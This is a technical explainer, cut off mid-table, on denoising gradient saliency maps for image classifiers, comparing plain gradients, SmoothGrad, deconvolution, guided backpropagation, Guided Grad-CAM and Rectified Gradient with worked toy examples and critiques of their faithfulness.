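# Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and other ways of masking gradients to denoise saliency maps

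## Gradient saliency maps and why they look noisy

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each pixel of a picture affects the output of a neural network. Researchers use these maps mostly on image classifiers, for instance to see whether a network that separates wolves from huskies responds to the animals or to the snow behind them. The original version is the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, drawn as an image. It takes little computation and is mathematically exact, but it looks noisy, with bright dots scattered over both object and background. Since 2013 researchers have proposed several ways of cleaning it. One family, which includes deconvolution and guided backpropagation, discards part of the signal as it travels back from the score to the pixels. Researchers disagree about whether the cleaned map still describes the network.

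### From pixels to a class score

Nearly all of this work concerns convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter is a grid of weights, say 3 by 3. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so each output number depends on one small patch. An activation function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Max-pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value from each small neighbourhood. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, each output number depends on a large part of the image. The last layers combine these numbers into one number per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Softmax then converts the logits into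 probabilities that add up to one.

Computing the logits from the pixels is the forward pass. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review of the field, write it as a single nested formula:

f(x) = Wₘ φ( … φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + bₘ

Here x is the image, each W holds a layer's weights, each b holds the constants the layer adds, and φ is the activation function. Convolution fits the formula because it is a matrix multiplication once the pixels are arranged in the right order.

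### The backward pass

By the chain rule, the derivative of a nested function is the product of the derivatives of its steps. Backpropagation applies this rule one layer at a time, starting with the value 1 at the chosen logit. At each layer, it converts the derivative of the logit with respect to the layer's output into the derivative with respect to the layer's input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and backpropagation continues down to the pixels.

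Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wrote out the rule for passing the signal back through each type of layer. At a convolution, the signal is convolved with the flipped filter, so each input value collects signal from all the outputs it contributed to. At a max-pooling layer, the whole signal goes to the position that held the maximum, and the other positions get zero. At a ReLU, the signal passes only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. This last rule, the forward mask, does not depend on the sign of the backward signal, so a negative signal passes through an active unit unchanged.

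A network with two pixels illustrates this. The left pixel has the value 3 and the right pixel has the value 1. Unit A computes left minus right, which is 2. Unit B computes right minus left, which is −2, and ReLU turns that into 0. The logit is 2A + 5B, so it equals 4. In the backward pass, a signal of 2 arrives at A and a signal of 5 at B. The forward mask blocks the 5 because B was inactive. The derivative of the logit is therefore +2 for the left pixel and −2 for the right one.

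### What the plain gradient map measures

Simonyan and colleagues motivated their map with a linear classifier. If the score were S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each entry in w would give the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it well, with the derivatives ∂S/∂I at I₀ as its weights. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel. They kept the largest absolute value of the three and drew it as brightness. The result is the plain gradient map, which takes a single backward pass to compute.

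A bright pixel is one where the class score is highly sensitive to a very small change in that pixel alone. This is narrower than "importance". The map does not show the effect of deleting the pixel or painting it grey, because those are large changes. Its values also do not add up to the score, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so they cannot be read as shares of the decision.

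The score in question is normally the logit and not the probability. Simonyan and colleagues, who met the same choice when they generated images to maximise a class score, noted that a class probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, add a second reason. Write pᵢ for the probability of class i and zᵢ for its logit. The gradient of the probability is then

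∇pᵢ = pᵢ (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ)

The gradient of the softmax probability is ∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit for class i. It is close to zero when pᵢ is close to 0, because of the factor pᵢ, and also when pᵢ is close to 1, because the sum is then almost equal to ∇zᵢ. A saliency map of the probability would therefore be almost blank for the images that the network classifies most confidently.

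How the map is drawn also affects how noisy it looks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a few pixels have far higher derivatives than the rest, so a map can look almost entirely black unless the values are capped, for example at the 99th percentile. They also found that absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most of these networks train. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one.

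Although the saliency map is noisy, it contains information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used it in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a program has to draw a box around the object. They took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30 per cent as samples of the background, and a colour-based segmentation algorithm filled in the rest. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although their network had never been trained on boxes. Much of this performance depended on the segmentation step. The result supports the claim that bright pixels cluster on the object, but it doesn't show that each bright pixel is meaningful.

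### Three explanations for the speckle

By 2017 there were three accounts of why the map looks as it does.

The simplest explanation for the noise is that the map is right. Pixels scattered over the image may really be central to the network's decision, and the map may look noisy only because people expect it to outline the object. Smilkov and colleagues said this possibility could not be ruled out in advance. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) later tested it in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random pixel values, and trained a network on the result. The corner could not help with classification, yet the maps were not zero there. This is good evidence against reading brightness as relevance to the task. It is not evidence that the derivative is wrong, because slightly changing the corner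 pixels does change the network's logit a little. "Faithful" can mean that a map shows which pixels are relevant to the task or which pixels affect the logit, and a lot of later disagreement about saliency maps involves this ambiguity.

Another possible explanation is that the derivatives change abruptly between nearly identical images. A network built from ReLUs and max-pooling is piecewise linear, so its derivative is constant within a small region of image space and jumps at the border, where some unit switches on or off. In the two-pixel network, the derivatives are +2 and −2 as long as the left pixel is brighter. If the right pixel becomes slightly brighter than the left, A shuts off, B opens, and the derivatives flip to −5 and +5, although the logit hardly changes. A real network has a great many such borders. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a tiny amount of random noise to an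 image, too little for a person to notice or for the network to misclassify the image at any step. They tracked the derivatives for a single pixel, which swung widely relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. If this explanation is right, the speckle depends on where the image happens to lie among the borders, and a neighbouring image would give different dots. The published demonstration covers only one pixel of one image, and Smilkov and colleagues called the idea a conjecture.

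*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) helps explain this noise mathematically by splitting the network's function into waves of different frequencies, where frequency means how quickly the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes. Differentiation multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency. For example, the wave 0.01·sin(1000x) never moves the score by more than 0.01 from its mean, but its slope reaches 10, enough to hide a trend with slope 1 that decides the classification. Taking the gradient therefore exaggerates small, rapid variations in the function.

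The remaining explanation is saturation. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero because the score has levelled off. For example, the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, yet removing the feature by setting x to 0 would drop the score from 1 to 0. Methods such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, were developed in response to this problem. Saturation explains well why an obvious part of an object can stay dark, but it explains the speckle in the background only indirectly. If the object's values are small, the speckle looks brighter by comparison.

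In 2019, Kim and colleagues criticized the practice of building methods on these explanations without testing them rigorously. They added another explanation, that irrelevant features pass through ReLU and keep a nonzero gradient. The explanations are compatible because, in the same map, an exact derivative can describe the function accurately at one point, fluctuate between points, and miss a saturated feature.

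### SmoothGrad: averaging without touching the backward pass

If the derivative jumps about, an average over nearby images should be steadier. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes n copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, computes the plain gradient map M for every copy, and averages:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + g₁) + M(x + g₂) + … + M(x + gₙ)]

Every backward pass in this procedure is ordinary backpropagation, using only the forward mask. The user sets the number of copies and the strength of the noise. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, and that using more than 50 copies brought little visible gain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5 to 20 per cent noise and about 50 copies.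 In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because there was no known right answer to compare them with, and they allowed that the improvement might have causes other than the one they proposed.

The average of the gradients over all noisy copies of an image is the gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for the image is the original network's average score over those copies. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore converges to the exact gradient of the smoothed network, provided it keeps the signs. But the original network made the prediction, and its gradient can be quite different. If the toy network's two pixels are 1.1 and 1.0, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each, the left pixel stays brighter in about 76 per cent of the copies. Its averaged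 derivative is roughly 0.76 × 2 − 0.24 × 5, or 0.3, whereas the original network's derivative at that image is 2.

The strength of the noise also affects what the map shows. For the version that averages squared gradients, a spectral analysis by Mehrpanah and colleagues shows that differentiation emphasises high frequencies while the noise suppresses them. This leaves a middle band of frequencies, which shifts lower as the noise gets stronger. They prove that two noise settings can produce contradictory maps for the same network and image. Noise also pushes some pixel values outside the range found in real images, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range copies add noise of their own.

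One can also smooth the network before training rather than its gradients afterwards. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation function bends at zero, with ReLU as the sharpest case. On three image datasets, with ten random seeds each, the plain gradient maps contained more fine-grained detail the closer the activation was to ReLU. I think this is the best evidence for the hypothesis above that the speckle is a property of the function a ReLU network computes.

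A cleaner map of such a network, made after training, therefore omits part of the network's function, whether or not that part matters for the prediction.

### Two ways in which a map depends on training

Saliency maps can also vary from one network to another. This variation is different from the speckle within a single map, and it is visible only when comparing maps from several networks. The word "depends" needs care when describing it.

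An explanation of a trained network has to reflect what the network learned, so a saliency map should change when the network has learned something else, or nothing. This report calls that property dependence on learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate it with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the explanation is the gradient, (w₁, w₂), any change in the weights changes it. They also give a medical example. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gives the same explanation as one trained on the real diagnoses, the explanation has nothing to do with the relation between scan and diagnosis.

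Randomness in training also adds noise to saliency maps. A network starts from random weights and sees its training images in random batches, so two networks with the same design, the same data and nearly the same accuracy end up with different weights, and their maps of the same image can differ. Woerl and colleagues found that this training noise is often larger than the part the maps share. They care about it because scientists have begun to use classifiers as instruments. A pathologist might train a network to predict tumour growth from tissue samples and then inspect the maps for the visible signs that predict it. If the highlighted region changes with the random seed, it is a poor guide to the tumour. Averaging over noisy copies of the image does not remove training noise, because all the copies go through the same network.

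How much training noise matters depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a particular classifier for unfair decisions wants to know its quirks, including those caused by its random seed. The same quirks hinder someone who is studying a disease.

A saliency method's maps can be free of training noise simply because they don't depend on what the network learned. An edge detector, for example, draws the outlines in a photograph without using a network, so its output, used as a "saliency map", would be identical for every network. Agreement between the maps of retrained networks is therefore evidence for a method only if the maps also change when the learned weights or the labels do.

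## Deconvolution and guided backpropagation: discarding negative values on the way back

SmoothGrad averages the results of ordinary backward passes. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward pass at the ReLU layers and produce a clean picture in a single pass. Researchers developed both methods to find out what an individual unit inside a network responds to. They soon started the same backward pass from a class logit and interpreted the picture as showing why the network chose that class, which is a different question.

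### Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network

The filters in the first layer of a convolutional network are easy to inspect because they apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. Filters in higher layers apply to the outputs of other filters, so their weights are hard to interpret by looking at them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to show which pattern in an image had caused a given higher-layer unit to respond. They took the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and others had proposed for learning features from unlabelled images, and used it only to probe a network they had already trained.

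Zeiler and Fergus first run a forward pass on a photograph. They pick one unit, keep its output, and set every other output in the same layer to zero. They then work back towards the pixels, unpooling, rectifying and filtering at each layer.

Unpooling has to undo max-pooling, so the network records the position of each maximum during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call this record a switch. If a neighbourhood holds (1, 7, 2, 0), the switch points to the second position, and a returning signal of 0.5 becomes (0, 0.5, 0, 0). Rectifying means passing the signal through a ReLU. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

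Unpooling with switches and filtering with flipped filters are what ordinary backpropagation does at those layers. Simonyan and colleagues pointed this out within weeks, in the paper that introduced the plain gradient map. The methods differ at the ReLU because Zeiler and Fergus treated the returning signal as a reconstruction of the layer's values. Those values are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction should not be negative either. A derivative, however, can be negative, and its sign is meaningful.

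For each feature map (the grid of outputs that one filter produces), Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine strongest responses across a set of test photographs and projected each one down to pixels. Units in the second layer responded to corners and simple combinations of edge and colour, and some in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces. The projections showed that one feature map in the fifth layer was responding to grass in the background of nine photographs that otherwise had little in common. They also revealed artefacts in the second layer of a well-known ImageNet network, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. When they used smaller filters and a step of two pixels, the network classified images more accurately.

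Their paper also includes a test that separates what a feature map responds to from what the classifier's decision depends on. They slid a grey square across three test images and, at every position, recorded the response of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. Covering the region that appeared in the deconvolution picture made the feature map's response drop sharply, so the picture correctly showed what the feature map responded to. It was a poorer guide to the class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the dog's face mattered for both. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third image, the feature map responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. These are only three images, but they are enough to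 show that a picture can be correct about one feature map and still highlight the wrong part of the image as an explanation of the classifier's decision.

### Guided backpropagation, made for a network without pooling

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) asked whether convolutional networks need pooling. They replaced each max-pooling layer with a convolution that moves two positions at a time, which shrinks the grid just as well. Their ImageNet network had about a sixth of the parameters of the 2012 network that made convolutional networks famous, and its error was 41.2 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the older network.

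Switches come from a particular photograph, so a deconvolution picture made with them always mixes what the unit has learned with what that photograph contains. A network without max-pooling has no switches, so one can run it backwards without a photograph to try to see the learned pattern alone. This worked for the first three layers, but in higher layers the deconvolutional network produced no recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explained that a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it, and a usable reconstruction has to draw on a particular image.

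Ordinary backpropagation depends on the image through its forward mask, so Springenberg and colleagues combined that mask with deconvolution's backward mask, blocking the signal wherever either the unit's input or the returning signal is negative. They called this guided backpropagation because it adds a guidance signal from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation. The backward mask blocks the signal at neurons that decrease the activation of the unit under study. They stated that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, and described the result as an "imputed" version.

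To compare the methods fairly, they added 2 by 2 max-pooling to their trained network so that deconvolution would have switches to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because they had trained that network without pooling, they repeated the comparison on one trained with it, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. They judged the methods by how sharp and recognisable the pictures looked. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) used the same standard in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* when they called guided backpropagation the sharpest of its class. They also remarked, based on four networks and two photographs, that more accurate networks gave more sharply focused maps.

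Mahendran and Vedaldi then presented the same rule in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) as a combination of deconvolution and the plain gradient, which they called DeSaliNet. They noted its similarity to the results of Springenberg and colleagues, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes it as a re-invention of guided backpropagation.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the components of these methods in every combination. A backward pass can include or omit the forward mask, include or omit the backward mask, and either use the pooling switches or put each value in the centre of its neighbourhood. They visualised all eight combinations for a photograph of a trilobite. The object's edges appeared only in the combinations with the backward mask. The forward mask made them sharper, and the switches improved clarity slightly. With both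 masks and no switches, the fossil was still easy to recognise. This fits the earlier observation that guided backpropagation doesn't need pooling. Springenberg and colleagues had suggested that the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the switches.

The ReLU masks and the switches both carry information about the input image. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much by training a second network to reconstruct the image from the first network's output plus the masks, the switches, or both. The reconstruction error was 36 per cent lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone, and 15 per cent lower with both than with the switches alone.

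This complicates the methods' original purpose, which was to characterise individual units. A researcher first searches for a photograph that strongly excites the unit, then runs the backward pass from that unit. The choice of unit therefore affects the result both by setting where the pass starts and by determining the photograph, whose masks and switches steer the signal. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the photograph has the larger influence, especially for deep units. If the result shows a dog's face, this may be due more to the dog in the photograph than to the unit.

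### The three rules at a ReLU

Write z for a unit's pre-activation, the value that enters its ReLU in the forward pass, and R for the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The signal R′ that continues downwards is then

plain gradient: R′ = 1[z > 0] · R

deconvolution: R′ = 1[R > 0] · R

guided backpropagation: R′ = 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

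The first factor is the forward mask and the second is the backward mask. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) puts all three methods into one formula in which each mask can be on or off. The methods all treat convolution and pooling layers the same way.

Here is one layer of four units under each rule.

| Unit | Pre-activation z | Arriving signal R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
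| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unit 2 was inactive, so a tiny change in its input has no effect on the output. Deconvolution passes the signal of 4 anyway. Unit 3 was strongly active and lowered the score, and only the plain gradient keeps its signal. Unit 4 was barely active and contributed little, yet it sends down the largest signal under guided backpropagation, because the masks depend only on signs. Rectified Gradient, a later method, adds a threshold on size for such cases.

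Because deconvolution ignores the forward mask, it can reverse the signs in a saliency map. In the two-pixel network of the previous section, the plain gradient was +2 for the left pixel and −2 for the right, because the forward mask blocked the signal of 5 at the inactive unit B. Deconvolution lets the 5 through. B computes right minus left, so the left pixel gets 2 − 5 = −3 and the right pixel gets −2 + 5 = +3, which reverses both signs. Guided backpropagation gives the same result as the plain gradient, because it blocks the signal at B and no negative signal reaches a ReLU here.

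The −2 for the right pixel shows that a guided map can contain negative values. After the last masked ReLU, the signal passes through one more convolution before it reaches the pixels, and negative weights there can turn a positive signal negative. Elsewhere in the network, the next ReLU on the way back removes such values, so a deep network applies the backward mask many times.

Implementations can also differ in which ReLUs use the altered rule. The CLEVR-XAI evaluation tested two versions of each method, one with the rule at every ReLU and one with it only at the ReLUs in convolutional layers. In the second version, negative signals can pass back through the fully connected layers at the top.

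### What the backward mask throws away

Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue for discarding negative signals. In their account, a pixel can have a large derivative because it activates a feature that activates higher features, and so on up to the output, or because it activates a feature that switches off another and so changes the output. In the second case, the pixel is evidence that something is absent. An image lacks far more features than it contains, so evidence of absence would swamp the map. They use a variant that sets negative derivatives to zero at each layer before passing them down. A pixel is then highlighted only if some path leads from it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step.

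They applied it to a network that detects whether a photograph is upright. In one upright picture, the map traced the outline of a light fixture. In another, which the network had wrongly judged upright, it traced a wine glass. They suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a lamp, but called such readings speculative. The example is typical of how the method came to be used to explain decisions. It now starts from the winning class, and the reader wants to know why that class won.

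For that purpose, evidence against the class matters too. Take a network whose logit is

f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The logit is −4, and x₂ is the reason it is so low. The plain gradient is (1, −1). In guided backpropagation a signal of −1 arrives at the second ReLU and the backward mask deletes it, so the map is (1, 0). The function ReLU(x₁) alone would give the same map. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) makes the general point that both masking rules can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively.

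Explaining −f recovers the missing half, since guided backpropagation then returns (0, 1). The plain gradient doesn't need this second run, because its map of −f is the map of f with the signs reversed. A similar difference appears when comparing two classes. To explain why the network chose husky over wolf, one can subtract the logits before the backward pass or subtract the maps after it. Both methods give the same map with the plain gradient, but different maps with guided backpropagation.

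Evidence in favour of a class can disappear as well. At x = 0.5, the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section has a derivative of +1. This is the product of two negative derivatives, because raising x lowers the hidden unit and raising the hidden unit lowers the score. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 that arrives at the hidden unit and returns 0, so x gets no credit even though raising it raises the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* discusses this failure for a hidden unit with two inputs. The defence by Joshi and Guerzhoy covers this case in a sense, since x acts by suppressing the hidden unit. But a network can reach a decision by suppressing a rival feature, and whether a map should omit that depends on what the reader wants to know.

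### The same function, two different maps

Consider next

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

which is zero for every input. No pixel can affect it, and the plain gradient is (0, 0). A network that computes it in this form has two identical hidden units with output weights +1 and −1. When x₁ + x₂ is positive, guided backpropagation passes the +1 through the first unit, deletes the −1 at the second, and returns (1, 1). If a programmer notices that the function is zero and simplifies the network, the map becomes (0, 0). The result depends on how the function is written.

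A less artificial example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. At x = −2 the plain derivative is 1, but guided backpropagation returns 0, because the first unit is inactive and the backward signal arriving at the second is negative. At x = +2 guided backpropagation returns 1.

A variant of the zero function shows how the backward mask can weaken dependence on learning. Give the two units general output weights, a and −b, with a and b positive:

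f = a · ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − b · ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

For positive x₁ + x₂, the plain gradient is (a − b, a − b). The backward mask makes the guided map (a, a), which does not depend on the learned weight b. If training raised b from near zero to above a, increasing either input would lower the score, but the guided map would not change.

Two exactly identical units are unlikely in a trained network, so these examples prove only that the loss can happen, and how much happens in practice has to be measured. The damage is probably less than the examples suggest, because the backward mask acts on the total signal at a unit, after the positive and negative contributions from above have been added. The mask therefore loses only the cancellation between separate units. If both output weights belonged to a single hidden unit that fed two later units, the contributions could cancel before the mask is applied.

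### Guided Grad-CAM: multiplying two maps

Guided backpropagation produces finely detailed maps, but many users have noticed that the detail is often much the same whichever class they ask about. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by multiplying the guided map by a blurry map that does depend on the class.

To compute the blurry map, take the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer. They are small grids, perhaps 14 by 14, and each responds to some fairly abstract pattern. An ordinary backward pass from the class score stops at this layer and gives a derivative for every position in every feature map. Averaging the derivatives over all positions of feature map k gives a weight αₖ, which says how strongly the class score depends on that pattern overall. The map is

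Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map.

Suppose one feature map has the value 4 at a dog on the left, and another has the value 4 at a cat on the right. For the class "dog", the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, so the weighted sum is 2 on the left and −1.2 on the right, which ReLU changes to 0. If guided backpropagation gives 0.6 at an edge of the dog and 0.9 at an edge of the cat, multiplying by these sums gives 1.2 for the dog and 0 for the cat. Choosing the class "cat" instead changes the weights and reverses the outcome.

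If the guided map stays fixed, the product therefore changes with the class only through the Grad-CAM factor. Within the highlighted region, the most visible lines still come from guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees the dog's ears in crisp outline learns from the Grad-CAM factor that the area around the head matters, but the outline is no better evidence about the ears than it was before the multiplication.

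The method remains in use. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, studied a heart condition in which an extra pathway conducts signals between the upper and lower chambers. Surgeons have to locate this pathway before destroying it. The researchers trained networks to locate the pathway in one of 24 regions of the heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), using 8,842 recordings simulated with a virtual model of one person's heart. The network they chose to explain treats each recording as an image, with 200 time steps as rows and the 12 ECG leads as columns, and was right about 95 per cent of the time. They chose this design because it keeps the Grad-CAM map the same size as the input, which let them multiply it by the guided map and still tell the leads apart.

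For each correctly classified test recording, they took the absolute values of the Guided Grad-CAM map, then defined a lead's importance as its share of the total across recordings of the same class. Lead V2 ranked highest, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. This is encouraging because it agrees with an earlier simulation study in which V2 varied most with the position of the pathway. The network may rely on V2, but the guided factor may instead simply trace the larger deflections in the input, which could favour the same lead. Blanking one lead at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy would help to distinguish between these explanations.

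### Networks without ReLU

Both masking rules specify how to handle a ReLU, but many newer networks have no ReLUs. Transformers, which now handle images as well as text, often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. GELU lets small negative values through, so units don't divide cleanly into active and inactive. Transformers also have attention layers, which combine values through products and a softmax, and neither rule covers these operations.

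The exact calculation depends on the software. Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods for PyTorch networks, implements both rules by attaching a small function called a hook to each ReLU. During the backward pass, the hook receives both the signal arriving at the ReLU from above and the signal leaving it after the ordinary derivative rule. For deconvolution, the hook sets negative values in the arriving signal to zero and passes the result down without applying the forward mask. For guided backpropagation, it sets negative values to zero in the leaving signal, to which PyTorch has already applied the forward mask. The rest of the backward pass is ordinary backpropagation, and Captum does not remove negative values from the finished map.

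The code attaches hooks only to instances of PyTorch's ReLU module, so it attaches none in a network that uses GELU throughout. The backward pass then runs unaltered, and the function returns the plain gradient as if it were the result of guided backpropagation or deconvolution. The code raises no error, and its only message is a general notice about setting hooks on ReLU activations. It issues this notice before checking for any ReLU modules, so the notice appears even when no hooks are set.

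Hooks can miss the ReLUs even in a network that uses them throughout. PyTorch offers ReLU both as a module and as a plain function called inside the forward pass, and the hooks work only on the module. Captum's documentation warns about this and repeats the warning for *Guided GradCAM*, which calls guided backpropagation internally. If a network mixes the two forms, the backward mask applies at some layers and not at others, and the resulting map matches neither method.

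Such a mistake can distort research as well as individual pictures. A researcher comparing guided backpropagation with the plain gradient on a GELU network would find that the two maps match perfectly. Guided backpropagation would also seem as sensitive to random weights as the plain gradient, although in ReLU networks it is much less sensitive. Researchers can catch the mistake by computing both maps for a few images and checking that they differ.

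One could write a hook that deletes negative signals at every GELU, but this would be a new method, and findings about guided backpropagation in ReLU networks might not apply to it.

In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation to a system that answers questions about photographs. The system processes the photograph with a convolutional network that uses ReLUs, and the question with a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and has no ReLUs. Goyal and colleagues pointed out that only the word scores were therefore true gradients. The method had removed much of the evidence against the answer from the pixel scores, but none from the word scores.

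## Rectified Gradient: discarding small contributions as well

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation block signals based only on signs, so a barely active unit can still send a large signal down to the pixels. Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses size. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's activation by the arriving signal and blocks the signal unless the product exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues based this rule on their explanation of the noise in saliency maps.

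### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLU

Kim and colleagues argue that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. For example, a filter that detects edges responds to edges in the background as well as on the object. Where its pre-activation is positive, ReLU passes the response forward and lets the gradient through in the backward pass. A pixel's derivative is zero unless every layer has at least one active unit above that pixel, so a network that switched off background features early would produce a saliency map with a dark background.

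Their main evidence that the gradient can highlight useless pixels is the corner-patch experiment mentioned earlier. The patch measured 10 by 10 pixels. The network reached 73.1 per cent accuracy when trained with the patch and 74.6 per cent when trained without it. They inspected only an 8 by 8 area inside the patch, because a 3 by 3 filter at the patch's edge also covers real image pixels.

They then compared methods, this time putting the same random patch in every image. They thresholded the competing maps to make them about as sparse as RectGrad's, then added up the absolute values inside the patch for each method. A version of RectGrad with smoother handling of pooling layers had the smallest total. Ordinary RectGrad did about as well as DeepLIFT, which propagates the differences between the activations for an image and those for a reference image. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation,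 SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all had noticeable totals.

This comparison has two weaknesses. A completely black map would get a perfect score, so a low score shows only that a method avoids one kind of error. Also, if a patch never varies during training, the network has no chance to learn that changes in it are irrelevant, so nonzero derivatives there are unsurprising.

A second experiment tested whether background features affect the network's decision. Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, and marked which pixels belonged to the object. They then blanked activations inside the network, in random order, at either background or object positions. After each step they measured the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit, averaging over 50 random orders. Blanking object features reduced the gap more than blanking background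 features did.

The hypothesis also requires that background features pass through ReLU about as often as object features do. The evidence for this is weaker. Kim and colleagues looked at pictures of the feature maps and saw no significant difference in how often the two kinds passed through, but they left measuring the frequency to future work.

Kim and colleagues also traced the backward signal through Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. In a photograph of a lighter against a uniform background, the background signal was weak near the output and grew on its way to the pixels. They attribute this to the repeated multiplication in backpropagation, which makes noise grow exponentially. But the object's signal passes through the same layers, so multiplication alone doesn't explain why the background signal should grow faster than the object's. If it does, it makes sense to remove weak signals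 at every layer, because they may no longer be weak when they reach the pixels. In support of this, the competing maps still showed background noise after Kim and colleagues removed the lowest 95 per cent of pixel values.

RectGrad's cleaner maps do not confirm the hypothesis, because blocking most of the signal would darken the background even if the noise came from the rapid oscillations that Mehrpanah and colleagues describe.

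### Thresholding activation times gradient

Write a for a unit's activation, which is its pre-activation z after ReLU, and R for the signal arriving from above. For a threshold τ, the signal that continues downwards is

RectGrad: R′ = 1[a · R > τ] · R

RectGrad uses the product a · R only to decide whether the signal R passes. If it does, R continues unchanged. Convolution and pooling layers work as in ordinary backpropagation. At the pixels, RectGrad multiplies the arriving signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

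In the four-unit layer from the previous section, the activations are 2, 0, 3 and 0.1, and the arriving signals are 0.5, 4, −2 and 3. Multiplying each activation by its signal gives 1.0, 0, −6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first unit passes its signal, which is 0.5. Guided backpropagation also passed the signal of 3 at the fourth unit.

Kim and colleagues justify thresholding the product with a small example. Suppose the output is

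f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b

and the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0). The gradients are (1, 10, −100, 1000). If a rule may keep only one unit, four plausible criteria give four different answers.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product | Criterion that selects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
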